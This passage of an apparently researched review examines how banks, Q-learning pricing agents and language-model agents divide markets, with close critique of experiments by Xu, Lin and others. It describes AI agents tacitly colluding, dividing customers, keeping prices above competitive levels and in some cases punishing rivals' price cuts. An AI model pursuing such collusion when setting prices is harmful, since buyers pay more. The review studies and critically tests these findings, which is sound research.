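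These groups tend to cluster geographically, with some covering a few counties and others much larger areas. A bank that sets one rate for a group of neighbouring counties can't punish a rival in a single town, but it can do so across the group without raising its rates in the rest of the country. If contact softens competition between banks, it probably does so at the level of these regions, and an economist who measures contact by county will be using the wrong geographic unit.

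### A model that found mostly competition

Coble reached a different conclusion about US banks, first in his thesis and then in a 2019 working paper for the Central Bank of Chile. He studied the 30 largest banks from 2010 to 2013, which held about three quarters of domestic deposits. He used estimates of how depositors choose a bank to work out what each bank's costs would have to be if the banks were competing, if all were colluding, or if only pairs that met in at least a certain number of metropolitan areas were colluding. He then checked which assumption gave costs closest to those estimated separately from the banks' accounts.

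The best match was usually the one in which only banks that met in at least 164 metropolitan areas colluded. Just two banks met that often. Coble concludes that contact between US banks leads to "highly competitive behavior". But he showed only that almost all pairs seemed to compete, not that contact made them do so. The one pair that colludes in the model is also the pair with the most contact, as the theory of forbearance would predict.

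The result also depends on the year and on how he estimates costs. In 2011, full collusion fitted best, though no assumption fitted well. With two of his eight ways of estimating costs, the best-fitting threshold was 14 shared areas instead of 164. He estimates that depositors would have gained at least 1.5 cents per dollar from full competition, or about $100 billion in 2011. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with a market in which only two banks were colluding, and 1.5 cents per dollar is more than twice the average savings rate of 0.61% that Hatfield and Wallen report for 2001 to 2020.

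The most serious limitation for this question is that Coble had only national averages of each bank's interest rates and fees. If a bank paid less in the counties where it met a familiar rival, his data would not show it. Hatfield and Wallen looked for such local differences, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

### Whether banks stay out of each other's areas

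Low pass-through is restraint in a shared market. A sphere of influence would also require banks to leave a rival's main areas to it, and there is less evidence that they do. Fuentelsaz and Gómez, who studied how Spanish savings banks entered new areas after deregulation, prefer entry to prices as a sign of rivalry because entry is a firm's own action, not just a market outcome. They cite Haveman and Nonnemaker (2000), who found that firms entered markets where they would face moderate contact and avoided those where contact was high. Baum and Korn found a similar pattern among airlines, and the foothold explanation would fit both findings.

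The largest US banks haven't behaved as if they had agreed to stay out of one another's markets. *Banks in Space* (Oberfield, Trachter and colleagues, 2025) found that after the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s, large banks grew mostly by opening branches in new places. They went first to the densest markets, where they were bound to meet one another, and later to more marginal ones. In *Spillovers from entry*, Kuehn (2018) estimated a model of where banks open branches and found that banks with branches in many markets increased local competition.

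JP Morgan and Wells Fargo had something like separate territories in 2005, but laws that had long restricted banks from expanding across state lines are enough to explain this. In 2008, each bank expanded into the other's half of the country through an acquisition. Hatfield and Wallen found that this was typical of mergers: national banks tended to buy banks in places where they would meet rivals they already knew. Such purchases account for about two thirds of the rise in contact between banks since 2001. Hatfield and Wallen think the banks were seeking softer competition. Large banks could also just want to be in the same cities, but under either explanation they were moving into their rivals' markets.

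### Who is able to retaliate

A bank can usually see what its rivals are doing. The data company RateWatch collects advertised rates from more than 100,000 branches every week. Banks differ in who can act on this information. A branch manager who sets the local rate can match a competitor across the street but has little reason to lose money there over a dispute in another state. The head office has that reason, but if it has committed to one national rate, it can't target the county where the rival would lose most.

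Granja and Paixão found that after a merger changed the rate at one branch, nearby competing branches moved their own rates in the same direction, and those with the power to set rates moved further. This was ordinary competition within one market, but it shows that the power to set a local rate affects how strongly a bank responds. To retaliate across markets, a bank needs that power and must also be able to see all the markets, as a central office can when it sets a separate rate for each region. A direct test would compare such banks with banks that have equal contact with rivals across markets but set a single national rate. If fear of retaliation restrains rivals, they should hold back more from the banks that can choose where to respond.

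## Learning algorithms that divide customers without threats

The Q-learning agents that Xu and colleagues simulated divided groups of customers between them. Unlike airline pricing staff and bank managers, these agents can't think about what a rival might do next, and they keep no record of past prices, so they can't punish a rival for them. The August 2026 version of the paper shows how the division still happens.

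### Two agents and up to sixteen groups of customers

Two agents sell the same product and have no costs. One customer arrives in each round with a label that both agents can see, based for example on location or device type. In the basic version every customer will pay up to 12.5, so the agents can use the labels to charge different groups, or segments, different prices, but not to predict what a customer will pay. Xu and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 segments, with 1,000 runs of each.

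Each agent chooses from 200 prices, ranging from 1% of what the customer will pay to just above the full amount. The customer buys from the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. Under normal competition, both agents would charge the lowest price on the list.

In an agent's table of scores, the rows are segments and the columns are prices, so the Q-learning update becomes:

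new Q(m, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(m, p) + α × [r + δ × max Q(m′, p′)]

Q(m, p) is the score for charging price p in segment m, and r is the profit the agent has just made. The next customer comes from segment m′, and max Q(m′, p′) is the highest score for any price p′ the agent could charge there. The learning rate, α, is 0.15, and the discount factor, δ, is 0.95.

The last term links the segments. When an agent does well in one segment, its scores rise in all of them, because the next customer may come from the profitable one. Xu and colleagues call this spillover. In their simulations the next customer's segment is random, so an agent's current price has no effect on it.

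The agents start by choosing prices almost entirely at random. After t rounds, the chance of a random choice has fallen to e^(−0.000003t). A run ends when neither agent has changed its price in any segment for 100,000 rounds.

### One seller per segment, often at a low price

With a single segment, the two agents always ended at the same price and shared the customers. With two or more segments, one agent in each segment usually undercut the other and made all the sales there. The table gives percentages of all segments.

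| Number of segments | One low-price seller | One seller, price at least 25% of what customers will pay | One seller, price at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 46.3 |
| 4 | 88.8 | 55.2 | 26.6 |
| 8 | 86.7 | 39.9 | 17.8 |
| 16 | 86.3 | 26.9 | 11.8 |

The second column makes the division look more harmful than it was. An agent counts as the only seller if its price is lower by even one step out of 200, so a segment also counts as "divided" when two agents compete fiercely at slightly different prices. With 16 segments, about 59% of all segments had one seller and a price below a quarter of what customers would pay.

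Shared segments were more likely to be expensive than those with one seller. With 16 segments, 86% of the shared ones had a price of at least a quarter of what customers would pay, compared with 31% of those with one seller. The number of single-seller segments is therefore a poor guide to how much buyers are losing. Costly division was clearest with two segments, where nearly nine in ten had both a single seller and a price above that level.

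### Linking the segments lowered prices

Xu and colleagues also simulated customers who will pay anywhere from 5 to 20, with labels that sort them by that amount. They measured the outcome with a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the two sellers capture. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly pricing.

| Setting | Collusion index |
|---|---|
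| One segment containing all customers | 0.737 |
| 16 separate markets, each with its own pair of programs | 0.612 |
| 16 linked segments, with one program per seller | 0.261 |
| 16 linked segments, all customers willing to pay 12.5 | 0.253 |

About 26% of the total fall from 0.737 to 0.261 comes from going from one segment to 16 separate markets, which gives the sellers more information about each customer. The other 74% comes from letting one program handle all 16 segments. Linking the markets made collusion much weaker here, whereas in Bernheim and Whinston's theory it either helps firms collude or makes no difference.

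Part of the fall could come from how the agents explore. They make random choices less often over time, on the same schedule in every setting, so an agent with one segment tries each price at random about 1,700 times, while an agent with 16 segments tries each price at random only about 100 times in each segment. Xu and colleagues repeated several of their tests with equal numbers of random trials, but they don't report whether the index still fell.

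High prices in some segments also tended to go with low prices in others. Forbearance should produce the opposite pattern, because a firm that earns more in its own markets has more to lose from a price war and so more reason to leave its rival's markets alone. According to an appendix, however, the negative relationship in the two-segment case comes mainly from the roughly 10% of runs in which the agents shared the more expensive segment. In the other runs, where each agent had a segment to itself, high prices in one went with high prices in the other. This measure therefore does not distinguish the simplest divisions from divisions sustained by threats.

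With four or more segments, the agents colluded most over the customers who would pay the most.

### Why an agent leaves a segment alone

Suppose there are two equally likely segments, A and B. Agent 1 makes all the sales in A, for a profit of 6 each. It has conceded B, where its price is too high to attract anyone and it earns nothing. It therefore averages 3 per round, and with δ at 0.95 the value of continuing like this is 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60. The scores for its current prices settle at

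segment A: 6 + 0.95 × 60 = 63

segment B: 0 + 0.95 × 60 = 57.

Agent 1's price in B has never won a customer, yet it has a score of 57, all from profits in A. Undercutting agent 2 in B for a profit of 5 would be worth 5 + 0.95 × 60, or 62, before agent 2 responded. If every score were up to date, the score of every price in B would include the 57, so it would cancel out and agent 1 would undercut.

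But the agent updates only the score of the price it has just charged. Suppose it last tried the lower price during an earlier price war, when its best scores averaged 40. The update then moved the lower price's score towards 5 + 0.95 × 40, or 43, and that score hasn't changed since. Agent 1 picks the price with the highest score in the row, so it keeps charging the price that sells nothing.

One successful undercut wouldn't change this, because with a learning rate of 0.15 it raises the score only from 43 to about 46. It would take nine to raise the score above 57. By round five million, about when the average run ends, the chance of a random choice is about three in ten million per round. From then on, an agent would make an average of only 0.1 more random choices, however long it ran. It leaves B alone because it has stopped experimenting, and its calculation doesn't include how agent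 2 might respond.

This can't happen with only one segment. An agent that loses every customer there earns no profit elsewhere, so the score of its current price falls by 0.75% each round and halves in about 92 rounds. Before long another price has a higher score, and the agent switches to it.

The same rule also helps explain how prices become high in the first place. While the agents are exploring, they sometimes try very low prices, and each update adds the best available score to the result. This inflates the scores of low prices above what those prices can earn. The agents undercut each other until the inflated scores collapse, then both jump back to high prices and start again. If exploration has nearly ended when they jump, they can get stuck where they land. Division is much more common than sharing in Xu and colleagues' results because sharing a segment requires the agents to land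 on exactly the same price, while dividing two segments only requires each agent to be cheaper in one of them.

Agents collude less when there are more segments because the profit from a jump in one segment spreads over all the others. A few profitable segments can then keep the scores of competitive prices high in the rest, and the agents settle before most prices have recovered. An agent's best score rose sharply, by 5 or more within 500 rounds, about 31,000 times per run with one segment and only 234 times per segment with 16.

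An agent like this can still appear to retaliate. Suppose agent 1's operator forces it to keep undercutting in B, so that agent 2 earns nothing in either segment. The scores of agent 2's current prices then fall in both segments and would reach 43 after roughly ninety customers. If its other prices have scores of about 43, agent 2 will begin trying them in A as well as in B. An observer would see agent 1 enter B and agent 2 respond in A, as Edwards's theory predicts, even though agent 2 has no record of what agent 1 did.

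### When one agent knows more about the customers

In another set of simulations, one agent could tell all 16 types of customer apart while the other had to charge everyone the same price. The better-informed agent gave up many of the most valuable customers. In one run, it set prices too high to sell to the segments that would pay 15, 18, 19 and 20, and served the rest. On average, the better-informed agent earned 2.10 per round, slightly less than its rival's 2.24.

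In the segments it served, the better-informed agent charged only 34% of what customers would pay. It could have earned another 4.24 per round, tripling its profit, by changing its prices while its rival's price stayed the same. The uninformed agent could have gained only 0.47, because it couldn't cut its price for one group without cutting it for all.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern a "Bait-and-Restraint-Exploit strategy". The better-informed agent gives up valuable customers as bait, which gives its rival a reason to keep its price high, and it keeps its own prices low elsewhere so that the rival gains little by undercutting. Xu and colleagues describe this as "teaching" the rival to collude, but add that the agent doesn't understand why it works. These terms imply more purpose than the program has. The better-informed agent's table has 16 times as many cells as its rival's, so it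 tries each one far less often, and some of its apparent restraint may just be prices it never learned to raise.

The profits also depend on how much data each seller uses:

| Segments agent 1 can tell apart | Segments agent 2 can tell apart | Agent 1's profit per round | Agent 2's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

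If each operator chose how much data to give its agent, only the second row (or its mirror image) would be stable, meaning that neither operator could earn more by choosing differently. The operators could reach this outcome without coordinating, and of all the combinations tested, it gave sellers the highest total profit and buyers the lowest surplus.

### Pricing every segment at once, and remembering the last price

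In most theories of multimarket contact, firms set all their prices at the same time and can see their rivals' past prices. Xu and colleagues checked both features in smaller simulations, with 100 runs of each setting, 20 possible prices and at most four segments.

When the agents priced every segment at once, one agent made all the sales in 60% of segments if there were two, 55% if there were three and 80% if there were four. Prices were higher than in the main experiment. With four segments, 69% of all segments had both a single seller and a price of at least half of what customers would pay. Xu and colleagues think division was least common with three segments because two agents can't split an odd number equally. The collusion index again fell as segments were added, but this depends on how sales are divided when prices are equal. If a randomly chosen seller got the whole segment, instead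 of each seller getting half, the index would rise between one segment and two before falling.

In the second check, each agent could see both prices and the customer's segment from the previous round, so it could in principle learn to punish undercutting. The index still fell as segments were added, and it was much lower than for agents without memory.

This is weak evidence that punishment doesn't help such agents collude. With four segments, the agent's table has 128,000 cells, and if exploration fades as quickly as in the main experiment, the agent tries each cell at random only two or three times on average. It could hardly learn to punish from so few attempts. The paper also doesn't report how often the agents with memory divided the segments, so this check supports the claim about prices more than the claim about division.

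In a third check, Xu and colleagues replaced Q-learning with SARSA, a related method that updates using the score of the price the agent actually charges next rather than the highest score available. In 88% to 95% of segments, one agent made all the sales, much as before.

### Bidding for each other's brand names

Search advertisers bid to appear next to particular keywords, and one company can bid on another's brand name. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulates two advertisers bidding on three keywords, which are the two advertisers' brand names and one neutral term. Each advertiser's ad draws five times as many clicks on its own brand name as on its rival's, so each has something like a home market.

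A Q-learning agent decides which of three keywords to bid on, and bids what a click on each is worth to the advertiser, between 1 and 2. The winner pays the rival's bid, or a minimum of 1 if the rival didn't bid. Since an advertiser never pays more than a click is worth to it, bidding on all three keywords is the best choice for a single round, whatever the rival does.

Each advertiser earns 0.3 per round if both bid on everything, and 0.6 if each stays off the other's brand. The agents learned to split the market in 18 of 50 runs, and learned to bid on everything in more than half. An advertiser that abandons the split by also bidding on its rival's brand raises its own profit only from 0.6 to about 0.63, but reduces its rival's to about 0.27.

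The split kept breaking down and re-forming. One agent would experiment with bidding on the other's brand and find that it gained. The other agent's profit then fell, so it went back to bidding on everything, and both earned little for a while. Each agent's score for splitting the market stayed high throughout, because it had last tried splitting when the other was doing the same, and eventually both returned to it. Neither agent has any memory of what the other did, though from outside the cycle would look like an intrusion, a punishment and a reconciliation.

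Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism "spontaneous coupling". The agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on what both do, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Neither learns what it would earn by holding back while the other competes, because they switch strategies at nearly the same time.

They worked this out in a simpler game. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it in a shared pot, which is multiplied by g and split equally. For any g between 1 and 2, each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. But when g is 1.8, the theory guarantees that the agents learn this only if they choose at random at least about two thirds of the time. In studies of Q-learning, agents typically choose at random 10% of the time or less.

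The keyword agents kept exploring throughout, choosing at random in 1% of rounds in the run that Banchio and Mantegazza show. The agents of Xu and colleagues eventually stopped exploring, which probably explains why their division stays fixed while the keyword agents' division recurs in cycles. The keyword agents also decide only whether to enter each auction, so their split is closer to Byford and Gans's territories than to price restraint in shared markets.

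### Whether the high prices would last

Xu and Zhao, who also co-wrote the customer-segment study, dispute part of this account in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They prove that in a single market, Q-learning agents without memory eventually reach the competitive price if they keep exploring at a low, steady rate. They argue that the cycles do occur, but that each one reduces the inflated scores that keep prices high. They also found that Banchio and Mantegazza's theory fits simulations poorly at some settings. The theory predicts more cooperation when agents explore less, but at moderate values of g, cutting exploration from 10% of rounds to 0.001% reduced cooperation.

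Agents may take too long to reach the competitive price for the long-run result to matter, though. The time they need grows extremely fast as δ rises, because random trials of unprofitable low prices repeatedly inflate their scores. Agents get there much faster if at least one of them never tries unprofitable prices. Something similar happens when a new seller enters and explores after the incumbent has stopped exploring, which suggests that a new agent could undo a collusive outcome that two established agents would maintain. The proof doesn't cover a division of several segments.

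If agents could work out what every price would have earned and update the whole row of scores at once, those in Xu and Zhao's market could settle only on the competitive outcome, even without exploration. In the example with segments A and B, the score for the undercutting price would move to 62 and become the highest. Banchio and Mantegazza reach a similar result for any game in which one action is always best. These results support the view that out-of-date scores keep the segments divided.

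*Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning agents can also lock in a high price because, by chance, they charged it throughout their experiments and so never learned that undercutting is profitable. By the same argument, they can lock in the competitive price.

Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that two learning algorithms of another kind end up close to the competitive price in a standard pricing game. These algorithms learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some other single action. The result still holds if each algorithm runs a separate copy for each of a limited number of situations, so customer labels alone shouldn't make these algorithms collude. Q-learning is not in this group because it can accept a lower profit now for the sake of later profits.

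High prices without threats don't always come from poor learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even when both sellers' algorithms pursue their own revenue effectively and neither contains a threat. In one case, the two algorithms are even in equilibrium, so neither seller could gain by switching to another. The paper studies prices in a single market, not the division of customers.

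### From simulations to deployed systems

The agents of Xu and colleagues took five million rounds on average. A shop with one customer a minute, day and night, would need nine and a half years to reach that number. Online advertising is much faster. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that Google's display network shows 24.17 billion ads a day, or five million every 18 seconds. Any two advertisers compete for only a small fraction of those ads, but they could still meet five million times soon enough to matter commercially.

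More advanced algorithms need less time to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used programs that learn from each result about nearby prices as well as the price they charged. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, which is still about six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of cases, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. Faster learners may therefore be more likely to rely on threats, although Frick's programs competed in one market and had nothing to divide.

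Firms can also train an agent in a simulated market first, as the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* did. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study in which collusion broke down once the algorithms moved from the training environment to the market. A division of customers seems especially likely to break down this way. Two agents that learned together each have high scores for the segments the other has conceded. If two firms trained their agents separately, both agents might have high scores for the same segment and would then compete for it.

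Another limit is that Xu and colleagues simulated only two sellers, both running the same algorithm with the same settings. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, this is true of almost all research on algorithmic collusion, even though theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder with more firms. A third seller that was still exploring could undercut the others in every expensive segment. The same source cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That study is evidence about prices in shared markets, and none of these papers reports deployed pricing programs dividing customers between them.

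Some of the other conditions are easier to meet. Rival sellers often see the same labels, because platforms such as JD and Alibaba supply customer analysis to the merchants that compete on them. The mechanism can also work without prices. In the support queue described earlier, r could be a customer rating, and an agent that did well on billing questions could keep a high score for leaving technical faults alone. This would happen only if the agent learned one set of scores across both types of task, updated only the action it took, and stopped experimenting before it had tried the other agent's work often enough. An operator can check all three conditions without knowing anything about the rival.

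## Language-model agents that leave each other's markets

A Q-learning agent can leave a group of customers to its rival simply because it has stopped experimenting, but a language-model agent can also consider how the rival would respond if the agent returned. The main evidence that language-model agents divide markets is an experiment by Lin and colleagues. The market in the experiment is simple enough to calculate how much of the division can be explained only by a threat of retaliation.

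### What the agents knew

The first version of the experiment, from 2024, used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The May 2025 revision used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each run paired two copies of the same model, so a difference in ability couldn't explain the result. The agents chose quantities of goods A and B without knowing when the game would end. They couldn't exchange messages or see each other's costs or profits, but each could usually work out its rival's output from its own quantity and market share.

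The prompt did not mention dividing the market, but parts of it could push an agent towards or away from doing so. According to the prompt, making very little of a good, "or even none", might be justified if this raised profit, especially when the good was expensive to make. An agent that can make one good for 40 and the other for 50 could take this as a hint to drop the second. The prompt also encouraged agents to keep testing changes of 15 to 20 units in both directions, and to make the tests smaller as they became more confident. The stated goal was long-run profit, which the prompt said agents could achieve by maximising profit in each round. An agent that followed this advice literally would return to a market it had left whenever doing so would raise that round's profit.

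### How far they divided the market

In the GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe in most detail, the concentration index (HHI) was 1.0 in both markets, so each good had a single seller. Consumer surplus was 72.6% of its level in the single-round equilibrium. If the two goods sold in equal amounts, that implies sales of about 62.5 units of each at a price of about 69, close to the 60 units a monopolist would sell at a price of 70.

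Lin and colleagues report that many of the six models could divide the markets, but only a few also limited output at buyers' expense. To see whether randomness mattered, they ran GPT-4.1 at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. They did five runs at each temperature for each of two sets of costs. The results differed significantly from the single-round equilibrium. The agents also divided the markets in a run where one good cost 49 and the other 50.

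However, the significance test for concentration is easy to pass. With equal costs, the competitive HHI is 0.5, the minimum for two firms, so any unevenness in the firms' shares, even if random, raises the average above it. With costs of 40 and 50, the competitive HHI is about 0.54, still close to the minimum. Passing the test therefore shows only that the agents weren't playing the single-round equilibrium exactly. An HHI of 1.0 is much stronger evidence of division.

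### Dividing a market while keeping prices low

The first version of the experiment shows why division and harm to buyers need separate measures. *Institutional AI*, which repeated the experiment with newer models, reports that all ten original runs with costs of 40 and 50 ended in nearly complete specialisation. Yet the agents often produced more than a monopolist would, and many settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other.

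If both agents do this in mirror image, 85 units of each good go on sale at a price of 57.5, well below the competitive price of about 63. Each agent earns about 1,438 per round, slightly less than the competitive 1,444, and buyers' surplus is 34% higher than under competition. The agents have therefore gained nothing by specialising, even though their HHI of 0.89 looks like severe market division.

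In a similar case in the revised version, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent noted that its rival had abandoned good A and was making 85 units of good B. The Claude agent could then sell A at 72.5. But the rival's 85 units alone were enough to push the price of B down to 57.5, so buyers of A paid more than under competition and buyers of B paid less.

An agent also gives up less by staying out of a market when its rival overproduces there. The gain of 200 from returning to an abandoned good assumes that the rival supplies 60 units of it. If the rival supplies 80, the agent does best by returning with 10 units, which gains it only 50. If the rival supplies 100, returning gains nothing. An agent already selling 5 units alongside a rival's 80 could earn just 12.5 more by choosing the best quantity. Such agents may have divided the markets by each flooding the market for the good it makes more cheaply,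 rather than through mutual restraint.

### How much the cost difference explains

The run with low consumer surplus is harder to explain this way, because both agents must have kept output near the monopoly level. The earlier calculation assumed that the division ends permanently if an agent returns to a market it left. The table extends that calculation to all three sets of costs in the experiment.

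| Cost of own good / other good | Profit per agent, competing | Profit per agent, divided | Buyers' surplus when divided (competitive = 1) | Gain from one round of return | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 50 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 0.67 | 200 | 356 | 0.36 |
| 49 / 50 | 1,134 | 1,300 | 0.57 | 300 | 166 | 0.64 |
| 50 / 50 | 1,111 | 1,250 | 0.56 | 313 | 139 | 0.69 |

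A larger cost difference makes the division easier to sustain. An agent gains less by returning to a good it makes expensively, and it has more to lose because specialising saves on production costs. The cost difference cancelled out of the condition on δ for the price-setting firms with home markets discussed earlier, but here it nearly halves the discount factor the agents need.

Part of the specialisation is also efficient. With costs of 40 and 50, dividing the markets reduces the combined surplus of buyers and sellers by about 3%, because the saving in production costs offsets most of the harm from higher prices. With costs of 49 and 50, dividing them saves almost nothing in production, and the combined surplus falls by 14%.

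That makes the run with costs of 49 and 50 more informative than the one with the larger gap. Under competition, each agent would have sold about 35 units of its cheaper good and 33 of the other. A cost difference of 1 can't explain why an agent would stop selling the second good altogether. It could have helped determine which agent took which good, since each had a slight reason to favour a different one.

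None of the three thresholds is very demanding for an agent told to maximise profit over an unknown number of rounds. But nobody knows what discount factor a language model acts on, or whether it acts on a stable one. Lin and colleagues write that the field lacks a clear understanding of how these models discount future payoffs. The arithmetic therefore shows that patient agents could sustain the division, but not that these agents stayed out for that reason.

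### Why nobody went back

Lin and colleagues argue that agents don't return to markets they have left because they expect retaliation. That explanation works only if an agent expects the rival to retaliate in the agent's home market. If the rival responded only in the market the agent had re-entered, output there would settle at the competitive level, and the agent would earn about 356 from that market every round, on top of the 1,800 from its own good. If the rival also entered the agent's home market, the agent's profit there would fall by 711, and returning would leave it worse off.

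In a run where no agent has returned to a market it left, an agent would have to foresee such retaliation without having experienced it. Language models may be able to do this, but the notes that Lin and colleagues publish show little sign of it. One GPT-4.1 agent advised leaving good B when total supply kept the price below the cost of making it. For a good that costs 50 to make, this happens only when more than 100 units are on sale. An agent that did not consider retaliation would also leave such a market, though it should return once its rival cut output.

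The paper presents another GPT-4.1 note as a clear sign of an agent staying in one market to prevent retaliation, but the agent gives mostly other reasons in it. The agent describes the good it had almost left as "thin-margin and volatile" and observes that the rival held most of that market. It mentions retaliation only as something to watch for. It also writes that making more of its main good hadn't affected the price, and concludes that it had room to expand. But every extra unit in this market lowers the price by 0.5, so the price could have stayed the same only if the rival was cutting its own output of that good at the same time.

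The agents' failure to return to markets they had left is more surprising because the prompt told them to keep testing. When the rival supplies 60 units, the most profitable amount for a returning agent to supply is exactly 20 units, which is within the range of changes that the prompt recommended. Supplying that amount would have raised the agent's profit for that round by 11%. Perhaps the agents expected that returning would lower their later profits. Or perhaps they had become confident, reduced the size of their tests as instructed, and stopped considering the other good. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody made an agent return.

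### Whether language models retaliate

Price-setting experiments in single markets give some idea of how language models treat a rival that undercuts them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four agents set prices for 200 rounds. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with little or no reasoning. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and markets of four Gemini agents 72%. An agent that cut its price from about 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

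Yet the agents seldom punished undercutting. During the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. In later rounds, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. The models that sustained the highest profits when competing only against copies of themselves were the least likely to respond once prices had settled, which looks more like inertia than deterrence.

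In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the agents kept charging 3.00, the price they had happened to post in the first round. This was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half its competitive profit. Any of them could have earned more by charging less, yet their notes described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had any reason to leave. If a language model can hold a price that lowers its own profit and explain it as cooperation, its absence from a market is weak evidence that it has worked out the consequences of returning. These were small models with reasoning turned down, though, and a stronger one might have noticed the mistake.

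Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured retaliation by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing its rival's next moves with those in the original. A firm that cares only about current profit will follow part of any price cut, so they counted a response as punishment only if it went further and made the cut unprofitable, or at least not clearly profitable. Of nine untrained language-model agents tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning punished the cut. It matched the cut in full, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like outcomes. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars did not start one.

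The same study suggests that two agents could respect each other's territory even if neither would defend its own. Tran and Yu found that small language models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but didn't respond when another agent undercut them. Models trained against a rival that sometimes cheated learned to match price cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn the same cartel profits, even though only the second kind enforced the high prices.

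In the two-goods market, an agent might therefore stay out because it has learned to expect retaliation, even though its rival, trained in the same way, would not respond if the agent returned. Edwards's explanation would then account for the agent's caution but be wrong that returning is dangerous, and the division would last only until one agent tried it. But these results come from agents competing in one market at a time, and an agent that ignores a price cut might still respond if a rival entered its only profitable market.

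### Restraint and failure to find the competitive outcome

Agents might also sell too little because they can't find the best quantity. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tried to rule this out in a single market where firms chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. GPT-4 first competed against a program that always produced the competitive quantity, then against one that always chose the best response to the previous round. It reached the competitive outcome in all three runs against each program. When two GPT-4 agents competed with each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, their output fell to as little as half the competitive level, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive price.

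Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the restraint was deliberate. Their comparison shows that GPT-4 could find the competitive quantity against a predictable rival. But when two language models are both experimenting, each has a much noisier record to learn from. They also point out that the agents invested nearly the ideal amount while producing too little. But the ideal investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than an ideal quantity in the middle of a range.

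Another experiment used five GPT-4 firms of different sizes. The four larger firms produced less than the competitive quantity, while the smallest, with a 5% market share, produced more and earned over twice its competitive profit. The smallest firm had the least to lose and held back least, as US Airways did among the legacy carriers. Prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. When programs that always chose their best response replaced the two largest firms, the remaining GPT-4 firms moved close to competitive output and the price fell almost to the competitive level.

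*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution in interpreting any gap between language models' behavior and the competitive benchmark. In its markets, 11 buyers and 11 sellers posted offers and could each trade one unit per round. Theory predicts six trades at $2.00, and human traders in a classic 1962 experiment came close to that within five rounds. GPT-5.4 agents averaged only two to four trades per round. They kept improving their offers a cent at a time instead of accepting one that was already profitable, and the round ended before they could trade.

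Average prices in the GPT-5.4 markets ranged from $1.82 to $2.13, so the sellers weren't holding back goods to raise the price. Both sides lost trades that would have benefited them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell short of the prediction, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest to it. Struski and colleagues argue that before researchers treat a departure from the competitive outcome as collusion, they should establish whether language models reach that outcome when they aren't colluding. For the two-goods market, that would mean also testing agents that care only about the current round. If those agents abandoned goods too, the division could be explained without a threat.

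The way an operator connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents that chose a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically set the probability of charging each price, moved towards competition. Like the first group, the agents in the two-goods experiment made a new choice every round from a detailed record that showed what their rival was selling. The same models might divide markets less often if they saw only a summary of their own results, but nobody seems to have tried this with two goods.

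### Newer models and mixed pairs

All six models in the 2025 revision are now old, and firms in the same market may well use models from different companies. *Institutional AI* tested three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same kind of two-goods market. It paired each model with itself and with each of the others, with 15 runs per pairing. The agents could see the last 30 rounds instead of 15. The prompt told them to explore many ways of dividing production between the goods, and to settle on one only once they were confident it was the most profitable.

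Without regulation, the average HHI was 49% above the competitive benchmark. With costs of 40 and 50, that would be about 0.80, roughly the HHI of a market that two firms split 89% to 11%. Half of the 90 runs reached level 4, the most severe on the study's scale of 0 to 4. Pairing different models didn't prevent specialisation. The average level was 2.9 to 3.6 for mixed pairs, highest for GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2.8 to 3.2 for identical pairs.

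These levels measure how unevenly the agents divided production, not what buyers paid. With costs of 40 and 50, a run counts as severe if either firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one good; under competition, the share would be 64%. The pattern of 80 units and 5 would count as severe collusion even though buyers do better than under competition. *Institutional AI* is therefore good evidence that specialisation carries over to newer models and mixed pairs, but much weaker evidence that these agents were restricting output to raise prices.

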